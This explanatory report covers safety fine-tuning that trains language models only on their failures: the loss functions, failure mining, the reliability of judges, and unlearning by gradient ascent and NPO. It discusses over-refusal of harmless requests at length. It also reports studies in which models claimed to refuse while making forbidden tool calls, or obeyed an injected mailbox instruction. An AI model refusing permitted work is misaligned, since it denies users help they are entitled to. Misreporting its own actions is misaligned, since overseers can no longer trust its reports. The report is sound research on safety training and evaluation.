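# Safety fine-tuning that trains a model only on its failures

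## What failure-only safety training is

Safety fine-tuning is training that developers give a language model, after it has acquired its general abilities, so that it stops producing harmful outputs. Most safety fine-tuning covers a wide range of risky requests, including those the model already handles well. In failure-only safety training, developers first look for cases in which the model misbehaves, then train it only on those.

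Suppose a developer collects 100 risky prompts, some asking bluntly for help with a crime and others putting the same sort of request in role play, and lets the model answer each one. A judge (a classifier or second language model that labels outputs as harmful, safe or a refusal) passes 98 of the answers and flags two. Broad safety training, the usual practice, would use all 100 prompts, with a good answer attached to each. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most methods assemble a dataset of prompts and refusals across many sensitive topics and fine-tune on it. Failure-only safety training would use just the two prompts the model failed on. This requires less training and seems to leave the other 98 answers unchanged. Whether it does depends on how an update on two prompts affects the model's behaviour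 on all the others.

### How training moves a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. When researchers treat the model as a probability distribution over responses, they call it a policy and write it as $\pi$. A rollout is a single response sampled from the policy. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

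Supervised fine-tuning works by imitation. The developer supplies a target response for each prompt, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in that response. The loss, the quantity that training minimizes, has no term for bad responses, so a harmful answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one.

Reinforcement learning needs no target. The model generates its own rollouts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Data generated by the model being trained, rather than by people or another model, is called on-policy data. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) describes a version in which the loss multiplies the log-probability of each rollout by its advantage, which is its reward relative to the rewards of other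 rollouts for the same prompt. If every rollout for one of the 100 prompts earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the update. Reinforcement learning on the full set therefore already skips the prompts that the model never gets wrong and, unfortunately, those it always gets wrong. As a result, broad and failure-only training differ less under reinforcement learning than under imitation.

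Reward alone would let a model drift a long way from where it began. Developers usually hold it back by comparing it with a reference model, a frozen copy from before training. The common yardstick is KL divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over responses $y$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{y}P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. For example, we can count a model's responses to one risky prompt as either refusals or compliance. If the reference model refuses half the time and the trained model refuses nine times in ten, the trained model's divergence from the reference is $0.9\log(0.9/0.5)+0.1\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37. Swapping the two models gives about 0.51. Because KL divergence is not symmetric, it is not a true distance, and a reported figure means little without its direction. Reinforcement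 learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less free to increase reward.

Preference optimisation works from comparisons: for each prompt the developer has a preferred response and a dispreferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the KL-penalised objective and used the fact that its best policy has a known form. That policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving the formula for $r$ expresses the reward through the policy itself, so a developer can train on comparisons directly,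 with no separate reward model. The resulting loss, known as DPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ again sets how strongly the policy is tied to the reference model. The ratio $\rho(y)$ compares a response's current probability with its probability before training. The loss falls as $\rho(y_w)$ rises relative to $\rho(y_l)$.

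Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight that shrinks as the policy separates the pair better than the reference model did. At the start, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a weight of one half, including pairs whose bad response the model would almost never have produced. DPO on all 100 prompts therefore starts by giving the 98 the same weight as the two. A developer who wants to focus the training signal on failures has to do so by choosing the pairs.

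### Prompts, responses and steps

Failure-only training is safety training that computes its loss only on prompts the model fails or on failure trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a run: the prompt, any reasoning, tool calls and their results, and the final answer. It is a failure trajectory if a judge or a verifier marks it as breaking a requirement. A verifier might check, for example, the final state of a computer environment. This definition doesn't specify which parts of the trajectory the training signal applies to, and similarly named methods differ on this.

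Some methods use the model's failures to select training prompts. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sample many rollouts for each adversarial prompt and compute its harmful rate, the fraction of rollouts that a majority of three judges labels harmful. They keep only prompts whose rate is strictly between zero and one, because a prompt with no harmful rollouts has nothing to correct and one with only harmful rollouts has no safe answer to imitate. Hard-example mining, an earlier technique from computer vision, similarly focuses training on images that a network currently misclassifies. Gupta and colleagues, however, train on the model's own safe answer to each selected prompt, so the harmful text never enters the loss.

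Other methods directly lower the probability of the failed response. The dispreferred half of the DPO loss does this, and negative preference optimisation, a technique from machine unlearning, keeps only that half. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines a close parallel in mathematical reasoning. One of its schemes gives wrong answers a reward of minus one and does not reinforce right answers.

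When a run is long, the correction can target individual steps. If an agent reads a mailbox, makes ten tool calls and obeys a malicious instruction at the eighth, much of what it did is worth keeping. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) repairs such a run by preserving the useful parts and revising the steps that caused the trouble. Imitating the failed run unchanged would teach the unsafe action. The loss still covers the whole repaired run, so only the repair is limited to particular steps. The paper counts a run as a failure if it falls short on security, usefulness, restraint in refusing, or the validity of its tool use. Because refusing a harmless task counts as a failure, a dataset of such failures can teach a model to refuse less as well as more.

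Cutting across all this is the question of what else goes into the training. A strict version contains failures and nothing more. A mixed version adds retain data, ordinary examples that are there to keep wanted behaviour in place: Gupta and colleagues test one that alternates each hard prompt with a harmless prompt built to look like an attack. Many safety methods, whether or not they select for failures, share a loss that Xue, Qi and colleagues write down in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026),

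$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between harmful prompts with refusals and benign prompts with helpful answers. If the harmful part holds only failures, the strict version is the case $\alpha=1$. Constrained reinforcement learning mixes in another way. It keeps a general reward for doing the task and adds a penalty that acts only when the model breaks a constraint. In mixed methods the safety signal comes from failures but the whole update does not, and the difference matters for assigning credit. If a mixed method preserves a model's abilities, the retain data may have done the preserving.

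### Why training on less might do less damage

The simplest argument for failure-only training is that broad training also changes the model's behaviour on the 98 prompts where it was already right, and can make it worse. The change can be considerable when people or another model wrote the target answers, because supervised fine-tuning then pulls the policy towards their wording even where its own answer was just as safe. Leaving those prompts out removes that source of drift.

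There is evidence that drift causes a model to lose abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues propose an empirical law that how much a model forgets when it learns a new task can be predicted from the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on prompts from the new task. They attribute the smaller losses under reinforcement learning to its on-policy data, which keep each update near responses the model already gives. Training a model on its own failures, with its own safe answers as targets, should have the same advantage.

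This support is weaker than it looks. Shenfeld and colleagues say the mechanism behind the law is not yet fully understood, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports only a moderate correlation, 0.52, between divergence and lost performance on other tasks. More importantly, the law covers different ways of learning the same task from the same prompts, not the difference between training on many prompts and training on few. Training on all 100 prompts with the model's own good answers may cause much less drift on the 98 it already handles well than training on the two failures with stock refusals from elsewhere. A fair comparison between broad and failure-only training therefore has to use answers from the same source.

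Another argument for training on a model's own failures is efficiency. *Self-ReSET* (2026), which presents a method for teaching models to recover from unsafe reasoning, argues that these failures capture the model's particular error modes, whereas trajectories from elsewhere dilute the training with redundant or irrelevant cases. This seems right, but it is a reason to expect the model to learn the fix faster and has little bearing on side effects.

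### Why the other prompts move anyway

Every prompt runs through the same weights. An update that changes the answer to one prompt changes the answers to others, and leaving a prompt out of the dataset does not leave the behaviour alone. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, make this exact. After one small step of training on a prompt $x_u$ with target $y_u$, the change in the model's predictions on some other prompt $x_o$ is approximately

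$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. $\mathcal{G}$ gives its direction and strength; in supervised fine-tuning it is the gap between the model's current prediction and the target. $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the model's current probabilities for $x_o$. The most important term here is $\mathcal{K}$, which multiplies the model's gradients on the two prompts and so measures how similar the prompts are for the model. Training on $x_u$ barely changes the prediction for $x_o$ when $\mathcal{K}$ is small, but moves it in the same direction when $\mathcal{K}$ is large, even if $x_o$ should have a different answer. In Ren and Sutherland's example with handwritten digits, training a network to recognise a 4 also raises the probability that it reads a 9 as a 4, because the two look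 alike.

Harmful and harmless prompts can resemble each other, as 4s and 9s do. "How to kill a python process" is about stopping a program, but it shares its most alarming words with questions about killing. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to refusals and argues that harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes have similar gradients, so training a model to refuse the former also makes it more likely to refuse the latter. This implies that, among the 98 prompts, those most like the two failures will shift most, and in a strict version of failure-only training, no training example counteracts that shift.

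Failures also do not show where the correction should stop. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but the training example pairs the whole request with a refusal, including "create a video" and "can you help me". From this example, the model could learn to refuse fraud, videos, or any request for help. To tell these rules apart, it needs a harmless request that shares the innocent parts, and a strict failure set, which counts only harmful compliance as failure, contains none.

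Making failed responses less likely carries a further risk. Ren and Sutherland show that much of the probability a penalised response loses goes to whichever alternative was already the most likely. That may be a refusal or a safe answer, but it could equally be the same harmful answer in other words. The effect is strongest when the penalised response was improbable to begin with, which is a reason to penalise the model's own failures rather than bad answers from a stock dataset. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that, on reasoning tasks, training on wrong answers alone or on right answers alone damages the model's reasoning.

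The spillover from shared weights that makes a model refuse harmless questions about Python also lets it refuse attacks that were not in its training. A model that changed only on the two failed prompts would have memorised two answers, and an attacker could use a third prompt. The dispute is therefore about whether the failed prompts are more similar, in the model's gradients, to other attacks than to harmless requests, and whether some training method can widen the difference.

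### What to measure

Whether failure-only training is worthwhile depends on three outcomes. The first is its effect on general capability. Wang and colleagues define the safety tax as the loss of general performance, in areas such as problem solving, coding and conversation, that fine-tuning on safety datasets "inevitably" brings. Because failure-only training might cause no loss, this report uses the term for the loss of general capability that safety training causes, without assuming it is inevitable. The safety tax of failure-only training is best compared with that of broad safety training that achieves the same level of safety.

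Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own measurement because a model can keep its scores in mathematics and coding while refusing innocent questions. Safety scores can miss the problem too. Researchers commonly measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. The training method does not cause every needless refusal. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, and also blames the choice of training data and the instructions given to the deployed model.

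The last is whether the training also prevents failures it did not include. The two flagged answers are a sample of the model's failures on an unknown number of prompts, and correcting those two shows only that the optimiser works. Testing for wider improvement requires new attacks, preferably of kinds the developer did not search for, run on the same trained model used for the capability and over-refusal tests.

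## Finding the failures and labelling them

Safety-tuned models misbehave on only some risky prompts, and often only some of the time, so developers must search for failures before they can train on them. This search, known as failure mining, usually runs as follows:

1. Gather candidate prompts, for example from a public collection of attacks.
2. Sample $K$ rollouts for each prompt from the model itself.
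3. Label each rollout harmful or safe with a judge or verifier.
4. Compute each prompt's failure rate, the fraction of its rollouts with a harmful label.
5. Choose which prompts to train on.
6. Hold out some of the failing prompts for testing.
7. Train the model, then mine again, because the trained model fails in different places.

Too few rollouts will miss rare failures, and poor labels will fill the training set with answers that were never failures.

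### Catching rare failures

A model samples its answers, so an attack that it refuses nine times may work on the tenth. If a prompt's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $K$ independent rollouts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For example, if a prompt fails 1% of the time, 64 rollouts have a 47% chance ($1-0.99^{64}$) of catching a failure, so more than half of such prompts will look safe. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 300 rollouts. Failures this rare still matter in deployment, where a million such requests would produce about 10,000 harmful answers.

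The search also takes a lot of compute. Gupta and colleagues drew 64 rollouts for each of 5,000 prompts and ran three judges on every rollout, producing 960,000 labels. This yielded 2,388 usable prompts for one model, meaning prompts on which it failed at least once but not every time.

If a model never fails on a prompt, training has nothing to correct, and imitating one of the model's safe answers mostly repeats what it already does. *AgentDoG2* (2026), a project that trains models to detect unsafe behaviour by agents, likewise limits its reinforcement learning to groups of rollouts whose scores differ. But a model may still fail on a prompt even if the sample contains no failures. Zero failures in 64 rollouts are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 4.6%.

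If every rollout for a prompt is unsafe, there is no safe one to use as a target. Dropping the prompt is awkward, though, because the model is weakest on prompts like this. Methods that only penalise unsafe rollouts can keep it. For methods that need a safe target, Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could write a safe answer, the target model could rewrite it in its own style, and the same judges could check the result. On the larger of their two models, they lost only five of their 5,000 prompts because every rollout failed, though a model with less safety training would presumably lose more.

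### When most flagged answers are harmless

Labelling is also harder when failures are rare. Suppose a developer collects 10,000 rollouts, of which 1% are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful ones (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 harmful rollouts and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 69% of the flagged rollouts are harmless, even though the judge labels 98% of all rollouts correctly.

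Sampling more rollouts per prompt does not help. If this judge's errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one of 64 rollouts for 73% of prompts that never fail. In the easier half of Gupta and colleagues' pool, 39% of the prompts had exactly one flagged rollout in 64, so a single false label could have put any of those prompts in the pool.

The damage from a wrong label depends on the training method. In the illustration, a method that penalises flagged responses would mostly suppress harmless answers. A method that imitates the model's safe answers is harmed less by false alarms, which only add easy prompts, and more by misses, which can turn a harmful answer into a training target. On a prompt where the model fails 90% of the time, the same judge would pass about 19 of every 100 rollouts as safe, and nine of those would be harmful. The training targets are therefore least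 reliable on the hardest prompts, which seem the most valuable.

The usual remedy is a majority vote. If three judges had the error rates above and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would catch 97 of the 100 harmful rollouts and wrongly flag about 12 harmless ones. The share of flagged rollouts that are harmless would drop from 69% to about 11%.

Real judges' errors are not independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out that language models used as judges can share pretraining data, later training procedures, evaluation templates and blind spots. They summarise the effect by the number of independent judges that a panel is worth,

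$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. On 300 pairs of responses from a safety dataset, three frontier models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.60, which makes them worth about 1.4 judges. Their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average member of the panel, at 71%.

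The judges in that experiment chose the better of two responses, which is a different task from labelling one response as harmful. But if the same correlation held for false alarms in the illustration, the three-judge majority would wrongly flag at least 1.2% of the harmless rollouts, about 120, and more than half of the "failures" would still be harmless.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports the same problem in language inference, where a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another. Nine judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Adding similar judges is therefore mostly a waste of money, but adding dissimilar ones is more useful. When Hossain and colleagues added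 five small open models to six frontier judges, the number of independent judges the panel was worth on the safety pairs rose from 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 67% to 71%.

### How accurate judges are in practice

How well judges agree with human labels varies widely depending on which outputs people check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most discouraging comparison, covering several kinds of attack on four open models. One judge flagged 6,642 outputs as harmful, but human labellers rated 5,205 of them, or 78%, harmless. Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless outputs. They also tended to mislabel the same outputs. One judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on outputs that the other three had all mislabelled.

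This test is hard because it contains only outputs that one judge had already flagged, and one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. Any attack that keeps trying until a judge flags an output will collect that judge's false alarms along with real harm. But failure mining works in much the same way, sampling many answers to adversarial prompts and keeping those that the judge flags. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges that did poorly on this test, was also one of the three on Gupta and colleagues' panel.

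Judges do much better on less extreme samples. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human annotator on 185 responses. Their chance-corrected agreement on which responses gave useful harmful content was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that take audio and video, a majority of five judges matched the human consensus on harmfulness for 89.6% of 500 responses. Most of the disagreements concerned borderline severity or cultural context, where the correct label is debatable.

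Good agreement on such a sample can still mean poor labels in mining, because harmful responses are usually much more common in the sample than in the data being mined. *SARSteer* (2025), which studies models that take spoken input, reports a judge that missed only 3 of 186 harmful responses but flagged 43 of 314 harmless ones. In that sample, 81% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of the responses had been harmful, the same error rates would have made only about 7% of the flags correct.

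All 43 false alarms were clear refusals followed by a harmless explanation of the danger or an offer of legitimate help. Penalising them would train the model out of the refusals that developers want. A second judge may be little protection, because any judge that reacts to alarming subject matter is likely to make the same mistake.

Other judges err toward missing harms. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked 270 of a judge's labels and found 26 missed harms, mostly subtle ones, and 10 false alarms. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that judges are worse at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance than explicit harms such as violence. However, it measures the judges' consistency rather than their agreement with people. If its conclusion is right, mining will produce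 a training set with too many blatant failures and too few subtle ones.

### Labelling what an agent did

An agent can do harm before it writes its final answer, and that answer may not mention the harm. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) describes a model that told the user it had to follow data protection protocols while it called tools to query and export the protected data. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six frontier models and found 219 runs that combined a refusal in the text with a forbidden tool call, even though the system prompt included an instruction to check that each action was authorised. A judge that read only the final message would have counted all 219 as successes.

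Developers can't assume that a model will refuse a request when it has tools just because it refused the request in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched versions of the same harmful requests, with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. Developers searching for failures only in chat would have discarded many of these requests as prompts that never fail.

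The label therefore has to cover the whole trajectory. *AgentDoG2* labels a run unsafe if any step in it is unsafe. Applying this rule to long runs is difficult. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,000 runs, about half of them unsafe, whose labels people had checked. GPT-5.4 caught 87% of the unsafe runs, but its precision of 68.5% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3, which was built for conversations, caught 3.8% of the unsafe runs.

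Longer runs are harder still for some judges. On a newer set that averages 49 tool calls per run, *AgentDoG2* reports 62.7% accuracy for GPT-6.1-Sol. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% on the same set without correctly flagging any unsafe runs, because most of the runs were safe. Another general-purpose model, GLM-5.3, reached 83.4%, so accuracy depends heavily on the choice of judge.

Where possible, developers avoid the problem by checking actions directly. A verifier can inspect the tool calls, or check the final state of the environment to see whether a file changed or a payment went out, as Yin and colleagues do for tasks in a simulated environment. Fixed rules always give the same run the same label, but they still make mistakes. The rules in *Behavior Beyond Text* flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, about the false-positive rate in the illustration above. One rule looks for words such as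 "bypass" and "contraindicated", which can also occur in innocent requests. Rules also detect only the violations their writers foresaw.

### Holding out failures and mining again

Developers who use the same rollouts to select prompts and to measure the original failure rate will see an improvement even if training did nothing. Measured failure rates are noisy. With 64 rollouts, a prompt with a true failure rate of 10% will often show a rate between 6% and 14%. The prompts with the highest measured rates were selected partly because they failed more than usual by chance, so their rates would tend to fall in a second sample from the same model. A fair test compares fresh rollouts from the original and trained models on prompts not used in training.

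How developers split the prompts into training and test sets also matters. Attack collections often contain many variants of one template, and a random split puts some variants in each set. The model may then do well on the test only because it has learned to recognise the template. Holding out whole types of attack is a stricter test. Yin and colleagues find and repair failures on one set of tasks and report results on another, which prevents direct reuse of tasks, though both sets come from the same benchmarks.

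After training, the original failure set is out of date because some of its prompts no longer fail and the update may have created failures on prompts that were safe before. Yin and colleagues therefore run the updated model and search for failures again in every round. This also keeps the data on-policy. Otherwise, a method that penalises failures would keep penalising answers that the model has almost stopped giving, and Ren and Sutherland found that the side effects are strongest in that case.

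Mining again with the same judge will not find the kinds of failure that the judge misses. Penalising only the detected failures leaves the missed ones as likely as before or makes them more likely, since they can gain some of the probability that the detected ones lose. If the same judge also scored the test, the measured attack success rate would still fall, so people need to label at least a sample of the test outputs, including some that the judge labelled safe.

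## Unlearning: penalising failed outputs without a replacement

The most direct way to correct flagged answers is to train the model to make them less likely. This requires no examples of good answers. The technique comes from machine unlearning, which began as a way to honour requests to delete personal or copyrighted data. Unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, without retraining it from scratch. Safety researchers applied the same method to harmful answers.

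A penalty on its own does not determine what the model will answer instead, and most of the method's problems come from that.

### Gradient ascent on harmful answers

Ordinary training takes small steps that raise the probability of a target answer. Gradient ascent reverses those steps to lower it. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to use it on harmful answers from language models. They argued that bad answers are cheap to collect, because users report them and testers can provoke them, whereas developers usually have to pay people to write good ones. They also argued that a developer with a small budget should first stop the harmful outputs, even if the model produces nonsense instead.

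Yao and colleagues took harmful question-and-answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and trained three small models on them. After about 200 batches of plain gradient ascent, the loss on the harmful answers had risen to about 60, a very high value, but the model still gave harmful replies to the same prompts. After about 1,000 batches, it answered those prompts with whitespace or random characters, but it also produced nonsense for harmless questions. When asked which language all Europeans speak, it repeated "### Answer:" over and over.

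The method they went on to evaluate therefore adds other terms. One penalises the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary questions, which come from TruthfulQA. An optional term, random mismatch, trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with unrelated answers taken from the ordinary data. The runs labelled "gradient ascent" leave out the mismatch term but keep the KL term. In the run on Llama 2 7B, the KL term had 20 times the weight of the penalty on failed outputs. Because these methods combine that penalty with training on ordinary data, the ordinary data may account for much of whatever ability survived.

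The table gives results for the smallest model, OPT-1.3B. The first three columns of figures describe its answers to harmful prompts that were not in the training data. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the text. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the original model, and a lower figure suggests more natural text. The last column is a reward model's score for answers to ordinary questions, where higher is better.

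| Training | Harmful answers | Diversity | Perplexity | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0.80 | 2.72 | −3.60 |
| Gradient ascent | 3% | 0.10 | not meaningful | −3.84 |
| Gradient ascent with random mismatch | 7% | 0.82 | 1.56 | −2.98 |
| Gradient ascent with a stock refusal | 3% | 0.82 | 1.42 | −3.26 |
| Full RLHF | 7.5% | 0.88 | 3.50 | −3.21 |

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method at the time, fits a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then trains the language model to score well on it. Gradient ascent left fewer harmful answers than RLHF and took about 2% of the computing time, and the paper's case for unlearning rested on this result. But the perplexity of its output is listed as "not meaningful" because most of the text was a single repeated character. A judge that checks only for harm will pass a blank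 reply, so the 3% harmful rate overstates how well the method worked. The version with random mismatch had about the same harmful rate as RLHF and produced text that was readable but unrelated to the question.

When Yao and colleagues used "I can't assist it." as the target answer for every harmful prompt, the harmful rate matched that of gradient ascent and the output was readable. This weakens the argument for leaving out a replacement, because a fixed refusal takes no effort to write. The effort of writing good answers is a reason to avoid a separate target for each prompt, but hardly a reason to have no target at all.

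The results also varied between models. On Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent without mismatch gave diverse text and cut harmful answers to unseen prompts from 51.5% to 1%, but lowered the score on ordinary questions from −3.34 to −4.25. Adding mismatch reversed most of that drop but turned the replies to harmful prompts into repeated characters, the opposite of its effect on OPT-1.3B.

These results show little about the safety tax. The ordinary test questions came from TruthfulQA, the same dataset as the retain data, and Yao and colleagues did not test mathematics, coding or general knowledge. They did notice a shortcut that such a test could miss. If the retain data were book text and the harmful data were questions and answers, for example, the model could learn to choose its behaviour from the prompt's format alone.

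The method also only loosely counts as training on the model's own failures. The penalised answers came from the dataset rather than from the model, and the original OPT-1.3B gave harmful answers to only 47% of the training prompts that Yao and colleagues sampled. On the remaining prompts, the update penalised harmful text that the model had not produced.

### Why plain gradient ascent collapses

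A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible output and converts the scores into probabilities. If an output has probability $\pi$, the derivative of $\log\pi$ with respect to its own logit is $1-\pi$. In ordinary training, $1-\pi$ approaches zero as the target becomes certain, so the steps shrink as the model learns. In gradient ascent, $1-\pi$ approaches one as the probability of the penalised output approaches zero, so the push against that output is strongest when it has almost no probability left to remove. The loss, which is the average of $\log\pi$, also has no minimum, so the optimiser never converges.

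Since every answer depends on the same weights, the extra updates also damage answers unrelated to the penalised one. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse and demonstrate it on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers first train a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them while remembering the rest. Under gradient ascent, forgetting improved briefly and then worsened, the model's usefulness quickly fell to zero, and its answers became gibberish.

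Stopping early is the obvious remedy, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would let a developer predict when to stop on a new task. On the 1% task, the model performed best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. In safety work, stopping early may also leave the model harmful, because Yao and colleagues' model was still giving harmful answers long after the loss looked high enough.

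### A penalty that fades

Zhang and colleagues' alternative is negative preference optimisation (NPO). It starts from the DPO loss and deletes the preferred response, leaving

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+\rho(y)^{\beta}\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the unwanted answer, the average runs over the set of such answers, and $\rho(y)$ is the same probability ratio as in DPO. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, this one cannot fall below zero.

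The difference between the two methods is easiest to see in their gradients. Because the reference model is frozen, the gradient of $\rho^\beta$ is $\beta\rho^\beta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Applying the chain rule to the logarithm gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1+\rho^{\beta}}\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

The gradient for plain gradient ascent is the same expression without the fraction. NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a weight on each answer, and the weight shrinks as the answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls from 1 before training, when $\rho=1$, to about 0.54 when $\log\rho$ reaches −10 and about 0.013 at −50. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 for longer and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

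A log-ratio of −50 is a sum over all the tokens in an answer. For a 100-token answer, it means that a typical token's probability has fallen to about 61% of its original value. For a ten-token answer, a typical token's probability would have to fall below 1% of its original value before the weight became equally small. The same $\beta$ therefore pushes each token of a short answer much harder than each token of a long one, which matters when a failure set mixes one-line insults with pages of instructions.

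The fading weight slows the drift but does not stop it. Zhang and colleagues prove, in the simplified setting of logistic regression with nearly unrelated examples, that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also credits the weight with limiting excessive updates on answers the model has already mostly stopped giving.

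The improvement on TOFU was large. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical test to compare the unlearned model with one that had never been trained on the forgotten authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When Llama-2-7B-chat had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed and kept most of the model's usefulness. With a heavier retain loss, it could forget 90% of the authors.

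The retain loss protected the other authors, and raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved the forgetting. The two goals conflicted only above 2. Zhang and colleagues suspect that retain data preserve the general form of a good sentence while the penalty removes the particular facts. If so, training only on failures, without retain data, may correct the model less well and also leave it less capable.

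TOFU gives high scores to behaviour that safety training should avoid. After NPO with a retain loss, the model answered questions about forgotten authors fluently but with the wrong facts, as a model that had never read the biographies would. Fluent but wrong instructions for a dangerous procedure could still hurt someone, and a judge would probably flag them. The competing methods that trained the model to reply "I don't know" also made it claim not to know common facts. This resembles over-refusal and is a reason, unrelated to cost, to omit the replacement.

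### Penalising only some of the tokens

NPO still lowers the probability of the whole answer, including words that nearly all other answers also use. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) found in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* that this can make a model less useful. In their test on TOFU, NPO reduced a model's usefulness score from 0.76 to 0.11.

Their remedy is to separate the unwanted words, such as an author's birthplace, from the general words around them. One way is to ask ChatGPT to mark the unwanted words. Another is to hide each word in turn and have a small language model predict it. If the model predicts the word correctly, the word is probably common phrasing. Otherwise, it counts as unwanted.

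Restricting NPO to the unwanted words still reduced the model's usefulness by 74%. The general words became less likely even though the loss no longer included them. Zhou and colleagues added a term that trains the model to keep producing the general words, which slowed the decline. They also changed the penalty so that it acts directly on the unwanted token's logit. A token's probability can fall because its own logit drops or because the logits of other tokens rise, and the second distorts the model's predictions more widely. When the model had to forget 10% of the authors, it kept about 70% of its usefulness under the full method and forgot more thoroughly than under the alternatives.

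Selecting which words to penalise did not remove the need for retain data. On MUSE, a benchmark in which models must forget news articles or Harry Potter books, every method that penalised text without a retain loss, including the one that selected words, reduced the model's score to zero on the news it was supposed to keep. With a retain loss, selecting words raised that score only from 42.4 to 43.7, compared with 54.6 before unlearning. On the books, where NPO had done badly, the gain was much larger, from 10.6 to 40.2.

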